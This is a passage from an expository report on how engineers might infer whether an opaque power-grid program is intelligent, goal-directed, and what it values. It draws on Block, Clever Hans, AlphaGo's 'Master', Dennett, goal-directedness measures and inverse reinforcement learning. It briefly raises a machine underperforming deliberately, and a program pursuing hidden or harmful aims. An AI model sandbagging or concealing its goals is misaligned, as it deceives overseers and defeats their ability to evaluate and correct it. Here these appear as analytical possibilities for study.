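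Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because nobody can calculate $K$ in general. Any program that describes an environment shows that $K$ is at most that program's length. But proving that the program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for years without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether such a program will ever finish. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, and a real test can include only some of them.

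Legg and Hutter answer that they are offering a definition, which a practical test could approximate. They suggest replacing $K$ with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test does this for letter sequences. Continuing *a, d, g, j* (with *m*) has a complexity of 9, and continuing *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* (with *g*) has a complexity of 12.

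In this framework, the tester designs the environments and decides what earns a reward, and the agent tries to earn as much as it can. But the grid program runs in only one environment, and the engineers don't know what it would count as a reward. They can still use the framework's weighting, under which coping with a dozen simple and quite different problems, such as a broken sensor, a new power station and a public holiday, is better evidence of intelligence than one night of spectacular performance.

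### Block's machine that only looks things up

All of these methods infer intelligence from behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that even perfect behaviour would not guarantee intelligence. He imagines programmers who record every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, a machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. It chooses each later reply the same way, by finding a conversation that matches everything typed so far. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies would always be sensible.

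Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason. This report uses it to mean the capacity to bring about chosen outcomes, and one could say that his machine has some of that capacity, within an hour's typing. His example then shows that behaviour cannot prove that a machine is *reasoning*.

Block denies that his argument credits every computer's intelligence to its programmers. Somebody thought of every line that the lookup machine prints, whereas programmers who give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems do not know what it will come up with. He compares the lookup machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seems to play brilliantly while contributing nothing. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour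 shows that it lacks intelligence, and that Block was wrong to appeal to its inner processes.

The other obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a conversation contains 100 sentences an hour, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but it gives the engineers little reason to worry about meeting such a machine. A grid with 100 switches has about $10^{30}$ settings, even ignoring weather and demand, so they can give a complete table a prior probability of practically zero.

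A short table is a more realistic possibility. Someone may have written down good responses to the fifty most likely emergencies, and the engineers may have seen only those fifty. They can test this with a situation the author could not have planned for, such as a fault at a substation that opened last month. They should also check whether the program is copying somebody, like Jones. If its decisions get worse when it loses contact with the neighbouring utility, the intelligence may be at that utility rather than in the program.

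### Clever Hans and simpler explanations

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked for the sum of two numbers, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. A commission of experts examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him with questions the questioner didn't know the answer to, and Hans almost always got them wrong. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly tensed slightly as the tapping began and relaxed when it reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

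The experiment worked because the two explanations predicted different results. Say that a horse that could add would answer 90% of questions correctly whether or not the questioner knew the answer, and that a horse that read people's movements would answer only 10% correctly if the questioner didn't know. Each wrong answer then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of reading movements. If the questions are independent, five wrong answers have a ratio of 59,049. The hundreds of right answers that Hans had given to people who *did* know were hardly evidence at all, since both explanations predicted them. (Hans was still good at something. Few people could have spotted those movements.)

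In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published a rule, now called *Morgan's canon*, that observers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him first lift it by accident while poking his head through the railings, and then slowly learn to repeat the action. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

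Morgan's canon is a useful warning, but it shouldn't rule out a higher-level explanation on its own. An observer can explain almost any behaviour by low-level mechanisms if they add enough special rules. If the grid program handles fifty unfamiliar faults, fifty separate reflexes would be a more complicated explanation than a general ability to plan, even though each reflex may be simpler. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. The engineers should still ask, as with Hans, what cue the program might be using. For example, it may seem to predict which lines will be busy because it reads the operators' draft plan for the next day. If so, it should do worse when they don't write one.

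### Complicated patterns

Some observers would look for intelligence in the pattern of switching itself, which may be intricate and strange. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, doubts in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that this can work. He discusses the songs of birds and whales, which sound to us like music and share some of its organisation. At least some of the elaborate parts of birdsong come directly from the complex flow of air in the bird's vocal tract. But finding such a mechanism would not rule out intelligence, because anyone who looked inside a human brain during speech would also find definite pathways following definite rules.

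Wolfram's book is best known for showing that simple rules can produce complicated patterns. In his rule 30 program, each row of black and white squares determines the next. A square becomes black if exactly one of two conditions held in the previous row: its left neighbour was black, or the square itself or its right neighbour was black. Starting from a single black square, the rule produces a pattern that is partly regular and partly as irregular as coin tosses. An intricate pattern is therefore quite probable without intelligence, and an intelligent system may do something as simple as closing one switch.

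Wolfram says that people usually test whether a signal has a meaning. But he points out that it is hard to tell whether speech in an unknown language means anything, and just as hard with data in an unknown format. This is a serious problem for anyone who has only the signal. The engineers can also observe the signal's effects, so they can ask whether a different pattern would have kept the power on, and whether the pattern changes in the right way when the grid does.

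### When a capable system does badly

A program's failure at a task is weaker evidence of low intelligence than an engineer might think. Block distinguishes the capacity to behave intelligently from the disposition to do so. Someone who is paralysed, for example, can have the capacity to give sensible answers without any disposition to give them. A machine could also underperform deliberately because it believed that acting intelligently was not in its interest, a possibility that needs separate treatment.

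Good reasoning can also lead to a bad result. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will say yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Similarly, the grid program could make the best choice given its information and still cause a blackout because a sensor was wrong.

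The program may also be unable to do what the engineers expect, or may have other aims. If it controls only eight of the region's 400 switches, it could have worked out exactly how to prevent a blackout in a suburb but have no way to do it. Suppose a capable program trying to keep the suburb's power on would leave it dark 5% of the time, while an incapable program, or a capable one with other aims, would do so half the time. A blackout there is then 10 times as likely under either of the last two explanations as under the first, but it doesn't help the engineers tell those two apart. So a failure doesn't show the limit of what a system can do, although a success that chance can't explain does show that it can do at least that much.

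### The Go player called Master

At the end of December 2016, an unknown account called Master began beating the world's best players of the board game Go on Asian websites. American Go E-Journal's *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (2017) reported that Master won its first 30 games on one site, including four against Park Junghwan and two against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and then 20 more on another. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reported that Gu Li, a Chinese professional who had lost to Master, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could beat it.

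People could tell from the record alone that Master was much stronger than its opponents. With an even chance in each game, the probability of 50 straight wins would have been about 1 in $10^{15}$. With a 90% chance in each game, it would still have been only 0.5%, and with a 99% chance, about 60%. So people could predict with some confidence that Master would win its next game, even though they could not predict its moves, many of which the British player Niall Cardin called "really new and surprising". This was much like the drive to the airport, and observers had the advantage of knowing the destination, because the rules of Go define what counts as winning.

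Most players also concluded that Master was an AI. Kotaku Australia reported that the professional Ali Jabarin was certain of this, though he wasn't sure which AI it was. A human this strong would have been far better than the top-ranked player, yet unknown to the professionals. An AI this strong was much less surprising, since Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the leading professional Lee Sedol earlier in 2016. Master's pace also suggested an AI, because it played about ten games a day with little or no rest and its results didn't suffer. Without the wins, the pace would have been weak evidence, since many people can play ten fast games in a day.

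Players could not tell *which* AI it was. The American Go E-Journal called the question "hotly debated". A participant in a forum thread, *Who's playing in Tygem?*, listed six strong accounts and programs, including AlphaGo and several Asian projects. Master had registered from Korea, and the only South Korean program the participant could think of was Dolbaram. Dolbaram was a reasonable guess, but the evidence was weak because an account's owner can often choose where it appears to come from. The wins did not identify the program either, because any strong enough program would have produced them, and nobody outside the rival teams knew how strong their latest versions were.

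On January 4, 2017, a message from the account read "I'm AlphaGo's Doctor Huang", according to Quartz's *The AI Master bested the world's top Go players*. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, had been operating the account. By then Master had 60 wins, no losses and one tie, which the site had recorded when an opponent's connection failed. Huang's role recalls Block's Jones. The players were right that a program had chosen the moves, but they could not have told from the moves whether the program was connected to the website or a person was entering its moves.

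Observers could also infer little from the games about what else Master could do. The games were fast, which favours computers, although the Go programmer Rémi Coulom expected results in fast and slow games to correlate strongly. All sixty wins were at Go, so they could not show whether Master could play chess, or even Go with slightly different rules.

Observers also could not tell from the games why the player was playing them. A company testing a product, a rival laboratory seeking publicity and a cheat who enjoyed humiliating professionals would all have tried to win. In a statement that appeared in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained that the company had wanted to check that its new prototype was working as well as it hoped.

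## Telling a system with goals from a mechanism

People who watched Master play Go online could predict its results by assuming that it wanted to win, though they knew nothing about how it chose its moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. In the *physical stance*, by contrast, an observer predicts what something will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. (Dennett also described a design stance, but the formal work on this question mostly omits it.) On his view, we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict it.

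*Agents and Devices* takes three examples from Dennett. The first is a stone in flight. Newton's laws predict its whole path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because two equally simple descriptions fit it: "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting". The third example is a game-playing computer, such as AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes a move for a given board position and plays well even without searching ahead. A description of its mechanism would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

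On this view, a system can have a goal even if it only reacts, as the policy network does to the board in front of it. Some current rubrics treat reacting and having a goal as opposites. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a scale for a system's purpose whose lowest level is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." The policy network fits the second half of that description, and an observer who can't look inside a system can't check the first half.

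### A calculation with rules and goals

Orseau, McGregor and Legg showed how to calculate which of the two stances to take. They contrast an agent with a "device", which an observer describes by a rule linking inputs to outputs. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the observer sees only its path.

The observer first works out how well the assumption that the triangle is a device predicts its path. A device chooses its next move from two facts: what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons) and which way it last moved. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives more than $10^{14}$ different rules. The observer doesn't know which rule is right, so the observer averages over all of them, including rules that sometimes misfire. This means giving each move a probability of 1/4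 the first time a situation comes up. If the triangle turns left, the observer gives "left" a probability of 2/5 the next time that situation comes up, and then 1/2 if it turns left again.

The observer then does the same for agents. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The observer calculates the best moves toward that balloon from each cell, and assumes that the agent makes a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$. The observer doesn't know the goal or the error rate $\epsilon$ either, so it averages over the four balloons and every error rate from 0 to 1.

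Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule. $M_d$ is the probability that the average device gives to the whole path, and $M_g$ is the probability that the average agent gives to it. If the observer starts at even odds, the odds that the system is an agent after seeing the path are $M_g$ to $M_d$.

A goal is most useful for predicting what something will do in situations the observer hasn't seen it in before, as a ten-step path shows. If every step is the only best move towards the red balloon, averaging over error rates gives the path a probability of 1/11. The observer had a 1 in 4 chance of picking the red balloon, so $M_g$ is about 1/44. If all ten steps run down a straight corridor, the triangle is in the same situation each time, and the observer quickly learns the rule "keep going". $M_d$ is then 1/286, and the odds are only about 6.5 to 1 for an agent. But if the ten steps take the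 triangle through five situations twice each, $M_d$ falls to 1/100,000, and the odds rise to about 2,300 to 1.

*Agents and Devices* reports the results as negative log likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of $1/M_d$ and $1/M_g$. A lower number means a better prediction. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the negative log likelihood was 18.16 for a device and 11.31 for an agent. The difference is 6.85, and $e^{6.85}$ is about 940, so the odds are about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The other odds in the table come from the same calculation.

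| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Nearly 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Over 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Switching balloons partway, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | A trillion to 1 for a device |
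| The same path, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy path is better evidence for an agent than the direct one because the odds measure how much evidence has accumulated, and the clumsy path was longer and harder to explain by simple reactions. These odds start from an even prior. An engineer who started at 1 to 999 would reach only about even odds after seeing the direct path.

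The random path shows that the better of two explanations can still be bad. The calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. However, guessing, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four moves, would score 138.6 over 100 moves, which beats both explanations. The engineers should therefore compare their rules and goals with guessing as well as with each other.

### How much depends on the observer's lists

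The triangle that switched balloons made exactly the same moves in both rows of the table. The observer's odds went from a trillion to 1 in favor of a device to 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent only because the observer now allowed that agents might occasionally change their minds.

The wall-following result depends on the list too. The only goals on the list were the four balloons. An observer who had included "stay beside a wall" might have predicted much of the triangle's path from a goal. The list of devices was also short. It had only devices whose rules depend on the cell ahead and the last move, so it left out a toy programmed with the exact route to the balloon, which would have followed the same path as an agent.

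This matters for the grid program because the engineers could easily leave out the right goal. Suppose the program is trying to keep one old transformer cool, but they have listed only goals about customers. Its switching will look aimless, and some clumsy set of rules will probably predict it better than any goal on their list. They would then conclude that the program has no goals, when they should conclude only that it has none of the goals they listed.

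Listing every possible device does not free an observer from deciding where to draw the line between agents and devices. *Agents and Devices* considers a list of every rule that a computer could follow, on which each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior probability. Some of those rules consist of a general planning method plus a goal, so every agent is also on the list of devices, with a description lengthened by the bits needed to write down the planning method. If that takes 100 bits, the odds for an agent can never get much above $2^{100}$ to 1, however long the observer watches. A prior that also penalises slow computation removes this limit, but it can make devices so improbable that everything looks like an agent. The paper suggests compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals, which may be sensible but is still the observer's choice.

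### Measuring how goal-directed something is

Instead of sorting systems into two kinds, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured how much a goal helps to predict what a system does. They start with a reward function $U$, which gives each outcome a number for how much the system values it. They then work out what a system with that reward function would do at each level of reliability $\beta$, from choosing at random to always choosing the best option, and keep the level that predicts the actual behaviour best:

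$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\big(\log \pi_\beta(D)-\log\tfrac{1}{n_D}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted policy, $D$ is a decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options in $D$. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. "Maximum entropy" means the predicted policy is as random as it can be for its level of success, so it contains no assumptions beyond the goal.

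In their main example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. A prediction that gave each direction a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

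A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. If the grid program always cut off the hospital, it would score as highly for goals about the hospital as if it always kept the hospital supplied.

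They also tested how the measure changes when a goal is easier. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the target from one square to two, three and four, and measured an optimal policy for each size. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. More policies do well with a bigger target, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aimed at it. But when a computer searched for the reward function that best predicted each policy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the target, and reaching that part is a narrower goal that fewer policies achieve.

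One of their theorems says that if a system can affect an outcome only by way of some earlier outcome, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier one. This is convenient because the engineers needn't wait years to see whether the program has goals. If it is pursuing something next month, there should be signs of it tomorrow. But a program that protects a substation in order to supply the hospital will look at least as attached to the substation. (Which of these it values for its own sake is part of the problem of inferring values from behaviour.)

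The measure also depends on which outcomes the observer looks at. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, anything that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. If the observer leaves out the outcome that the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. The engineers can't calculate the score from their logs alone, because they would need to know what would have happened if the program had acted differently. They might be able to work this out with a good simulator of the grid.

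### Allowing for ability

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might be doing its best with a poor sense of smell, or it might smell perfectly well and not care very much. The MEG score is 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these cases by comparing what a system achieves with what it *could* achieve if it used all its abilities:

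$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result within its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

Researchers asked language models to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the models could measure it as often as they liked, with an error of about 10% each time. A random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 cm on average. In a separate task, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and used its errors to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If a model should manage 17.5 cm but builds 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over the random average out of an expected 2.5 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.6.

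Most of the eight models they tested in March and April 2025 fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Models that could estimate heights well often took too few measurements when the estimate was only the first step of a larger task. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a capable system might also do badly through lack of effort.

The engineers can't apply this formula to the grid program, because they can't set it tasks and don't know its goal. But Everitt and colleagues also used a simpler test. They had a model build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and watched whether it tried again. The engineers could similarly reopen a switch each time the program closed it. Persistence alone wouldn't prove much, because a faulty loop also repeats itself, as language models sometimes do when they get stuck. Locking the switch and watching for a detour is still the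 better test.

Psychologists use another test to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. They make the outcome less valuable and see whether the behavior continues, as a habit tends to. If the hospital moved its patients to another building for a month, a script with the old address would go on protecting the old building, while a program trying to keep patients supplied would switch to the new one. This works only if the program can find out about the move, because otherwise it will protect the old building even if its goal is to keep patients supplied.

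### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one example, the maze has no cheese. Every path is then equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse looking for it can't be told from one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard say the definition therefore makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score in such a case is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so all mice are equally goal-directed.

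This objection succeeds if the score is supposed to measure how much the mouse wants cheese, because a hungry mouse still wants cheese when there isn't any. But MacDermott and colleagues say the score is best understood as measuring the evidence for a goal, and a maze without cheese provides none. Similarly, on a quiet night when every switch setting would keep the power on, nothing the program does can show the engineers whether it cares about blackouts.

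Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move, though they accept that this isn't a problem for MacDermott and colleagues. They then replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer models its choices. They suggest that the correction for ability could in theory deal with these cases, but it is hard to see how, because the formula divides zero by zero if the best possible result is the same as the random one.

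Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that comes for cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. An observer can test each possibility by changing the experiment, but there is always a more detailed version of the goal that the tests so far haven't ruled out. For the grid program, "keep the hospital supplied" and "keep the hospital supplied until the end of the year" fit the same records until January. This mainly makes it hard to say *which* goal something has. The engineers might still have excellent evidence that the program is pursuing one of the two, since both predict its behaviour far better than any script.

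Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Both mice want the cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what it thinks the first mouse expects *it* to do. The usual measures assume that everything around the agent is a fixed environment. Methods from game theory can handle several agents, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical limit more than a reason to think that the mice have no goals, but it would be a real obstacle for the engineers if the neighbouring utility had its own program, or for anyone analysing 700 cooperating agents like those in the Hugging Face attack.

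### Can any behaviour be given a goal?

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes a different approach, which checks only whether a system's behaviour is consistent with pursuing some goal as well as possible, given some beliefs about its surroundings, which can be wrong. It doesn't compare goals with rules. The goal is always to make some event happen at least once.

The answer is yes for every system. One reason is that if success doesn't depend on what the system does, everything it does is equally good, as in the maze without cheese. For any system that doesn't behave randomly, there is also an interpretation on which its behaviour is better than any alternative. The observer only has to say the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. For example, a thermostat could be said to believe that it can succeed only if it switches on at 19°C.

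*Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and presents it as a challenge for methods like the one in *Agents and Devices*. The theorem shows that nobody can identify agents just by checking whether they behave optimally for some goal. But the Bayesian method also takes into account how probable each goal was beforehand. As in Yudkowsky's argument about bits, a goal that spells out every action takes as many bits to specify as it explains. Someone still has to decide which goals are simple, and the theorem doesn't help with that. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* says that its framework cannot yet distinguish better interpretations from worse ones, and suggests that the answer may involve limits on what a system can remember or compute.

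The framework also shows how closely goals and beliefs depend on each other. Suppose a program needs to get at least one copy of a file to another machine. It has made one attempt, which had a 90% chance of working, and can't tell whether it worked. A second attempt would get through only on channel A if the first worked, and only on channel B if it failed. The program should use channel B, even though A is much more likely to be open, because the second attempt matters only if the first failed. An observer who assumed that the program wanted to get as many copies through as possible would wrongly conclude that it believed the first attempt had failed.

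*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets a stricter test. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. The test requires each internal state of a system to stand for a belief. When the system receives new information, its state must change as Bayes' theorem would change the belief, and its actions must be the best ones for that belief and some goal. In one example, the system's whole state is a number between 0 and 1, which Biehl and Virgo interpret as the probability it gives to one of two hidden possibilities. The test rules out many interpretations that would fit behaviour alone, but applying it requires knowing what happens inside the system, and the grid program is opaque. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also goes beyond behaviour, though what examining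 the internals can add is a separate question.

### A fact about the system, or about how well a model fits?

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that the observer chooses even where an agent's boundary lies. It uses Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment from physics. A box of gas has two chambers joined by a small door, which a demon opens only for molecules moving from right to left. All the gas ends up on the left, wherever it started. Someone who doesn't know about the demon could say that the gas "wants" to shrink, and would predict its behaviour quite accurately. Someone who counts the demon and its memory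 as part of the system sees no such goal. The first observer's predictions will start to fail, however, if the demon sometimes stops working the door.

The engineers might likewise attribute a planner's goals to the grid program if the planner types in a new target every morning. They could check whether the program's behaviour changes at weekends, when the planner may be away.

An observer has to choose the boundary, the outcomes, and the lists of rules and goals, but once these are fixed, the system's behaviour determines the result. The observer can't make a triangle that runs in circles look as if it is heading for a balloon. Some choices are also better than others because they lead to better predictions in new situations. If several engineers write down different lists in advance, and all of them predict next winter's switching much better from a goal than from any rule, the result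 probably reflects something about the system as well as the engineers.

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, thinks this still leaves out something important. She ran 50 simulations in which small artificial creatures evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had evolved perfect performance. In some of these creatures, signals only passed forward from the sensors to the motors, while six of the 13 also had loops in which parts of the network affected each other. An observer who described either kind as trying to catch small blocks would predict its behavior perfectly. But Albantakis argues that only a network with the right kind of loops forms a single entity with its own boundary, and that only such an entity could have goals that mean something *to it*. To find out whether a system is such an entity, she says,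 we need to know how its parts affect each other, which we can't learn from its behavior.

If she is right, perfect performance has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two kinds of creature, so it can't tell the engineers whether the grid program's goals matter to the program. Her argument relies on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, but other researchers also define "agent" more strictly than this report does. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness aren't enough for agency, and traces the focus on them to a definition by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. That definition also required an agent to be able to communicate with humans, which nobody has yet seen the grid program do. The engineers can still use a goal to predict what the program will do in the next storm.

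## Inferring values from behaviour

If the engineers find that a goal predicts the grid program's switching better than any rule they can write, they still need to know what the program values. AI researchers call this kind of problem *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and a computer searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with the policy and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. IRL is used in self-driving cars, because a good driver may find it hard to describe everything she weighs up.

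The usual method assumes that the system always makes the best choice by its own ranking. Each choice then rules out some reward functions. If the program can supply either the hospital or the warehouse district, and supplies the hospital, it must value the hospital at least as much. If it later lets the hospital go dark to keep two suburbs lit, it must value the two suburbs together at least as much as the hospital. Ng and Russell gave a general version that allows for delayed rewards. A policy is optimal exactly when, for every available action $a$,

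$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

$R$ lists the reward for being in each state. $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ give the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy and under action $a$. The discount $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state onwards if it keeps to its policy. The full condition means that no single departure from the policy would have led to more reward.

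Many reward functions usually pass this test. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons. First, a reward function that values every state equally always passes, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Second, changing the units of reward doesn't change behaviour, so a system that counts its reward in cents acts just like one that counts in dollars. Third, the observer may not have seen enough. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever y is on a shortest path to x. Its behaviour in this maze is the same either way.

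The engineers have this problem if the program always protects the substation that feeds the hospital. They could feed the hospital from a different substation and see which of the two the program protects.

More data from the same environment won't always help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem about systems that choose better options more often but not always. An observer can't tell from such a system's behaviour in one environment whether its reward function subtracts an amount when it enters a state and adds it back, adjusted for the discount, when it leaves. The two amounts cancel out, so the system's choices stay the same. For example, one program might get all its reward when the last home is reconnected, while another might get part of it in advance for each home and lose that part if the home loses power again. With the right amounts, no record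 of their switching in that environment would distinguish them.

### Planners and reward functions

So far we have assumed that the system is good at getting what it values. People often aren't, and their mistakes follow patterns. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer can infer about a system's values without knowing how rational it is. They were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any system.

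They divide a system into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the process that turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$. A perfectly rational planner always finds the best action, while a hasty one might take the first action that looks acceptable. The observer sees only the result, $p(R)=\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise. Even so:

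*For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.*

To prove the first half of the theorem, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function $R$ it receives, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The second half is true by definition, because a planner that can produce $\pi$ must do so from some reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never have produced it.

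Watching the system in more mazes would add no information here, because the policy already specifies what it would do in every maze. The ambiguity about squares x and y is different, since another maze could resolve it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because each one copies the policy into the planner or the reward function.

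| Planner | Reward function | What the grid program would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It values nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | It values only keeping to its routine |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | It hates its routine and always keeps to it |

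Few people would believe any of these about the grid program, but that is because they already have opinions about what programs are like.

### Reversing both signs

There is another way to make a new pair from an old one, and it matters more for the grid program. Define the reverse of a planner, $-p$, as the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Now reverse the reward function as well:

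$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi$$

The two reversals cancel, and the policy is unchanged.

Suppose a storm leaves the program with three possible settings for a district of 1,000 homes.

| Setting | Homes lit | Reward if it wants homes lit | Reward if it wants homes dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 900 | −900 |
| B | 600 | 600 | −600 |
| C | 100 | 100 | −100 |

The program chooses A. A competent program that wants homes lit would do this, since A has the highest reward in the third column. A perfectly self-defeating program that wants homes dark would also choose A. It would prefer C, but its planner always picks the setting with the lowest reward, which is A. The two programs will make the same choice in every other storm too. A clumsy program can be matched in the same way. If it wants homes lit but looks at only two settings and picks the better one, a program that wants homes dark and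 picks the worse of the same two, by its own rewards, will make the same choice.

The flip also appears in the usual model of imperfect rationality, which has a level of reliability $\beta$ like the one in MacDermott and colleagues' measure. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour in this model depends only on the reward multiplied by $\beta$. A system that cares twice as much and is half as reliable therefore behaves the same way. Reversing the signs of both the reward and $\beta$ also leaves their product, and so the behaviour, unchanged, though an observer can rule out this reversal by assuming that $\beta$ is positive.

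The likelihood ratio between the competent program and the self-defeating one is therefore 1 for anything the program does. Although the two behave the same in every situation, the difference between them would matter if someone changed the program. Suppose an engineer replaced its planner with standard optimisation software and left its reward function alone. The competent program would still keep homes lit, but the self-defeating one, whose reward function favours dark homes, would now black out the district.

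### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

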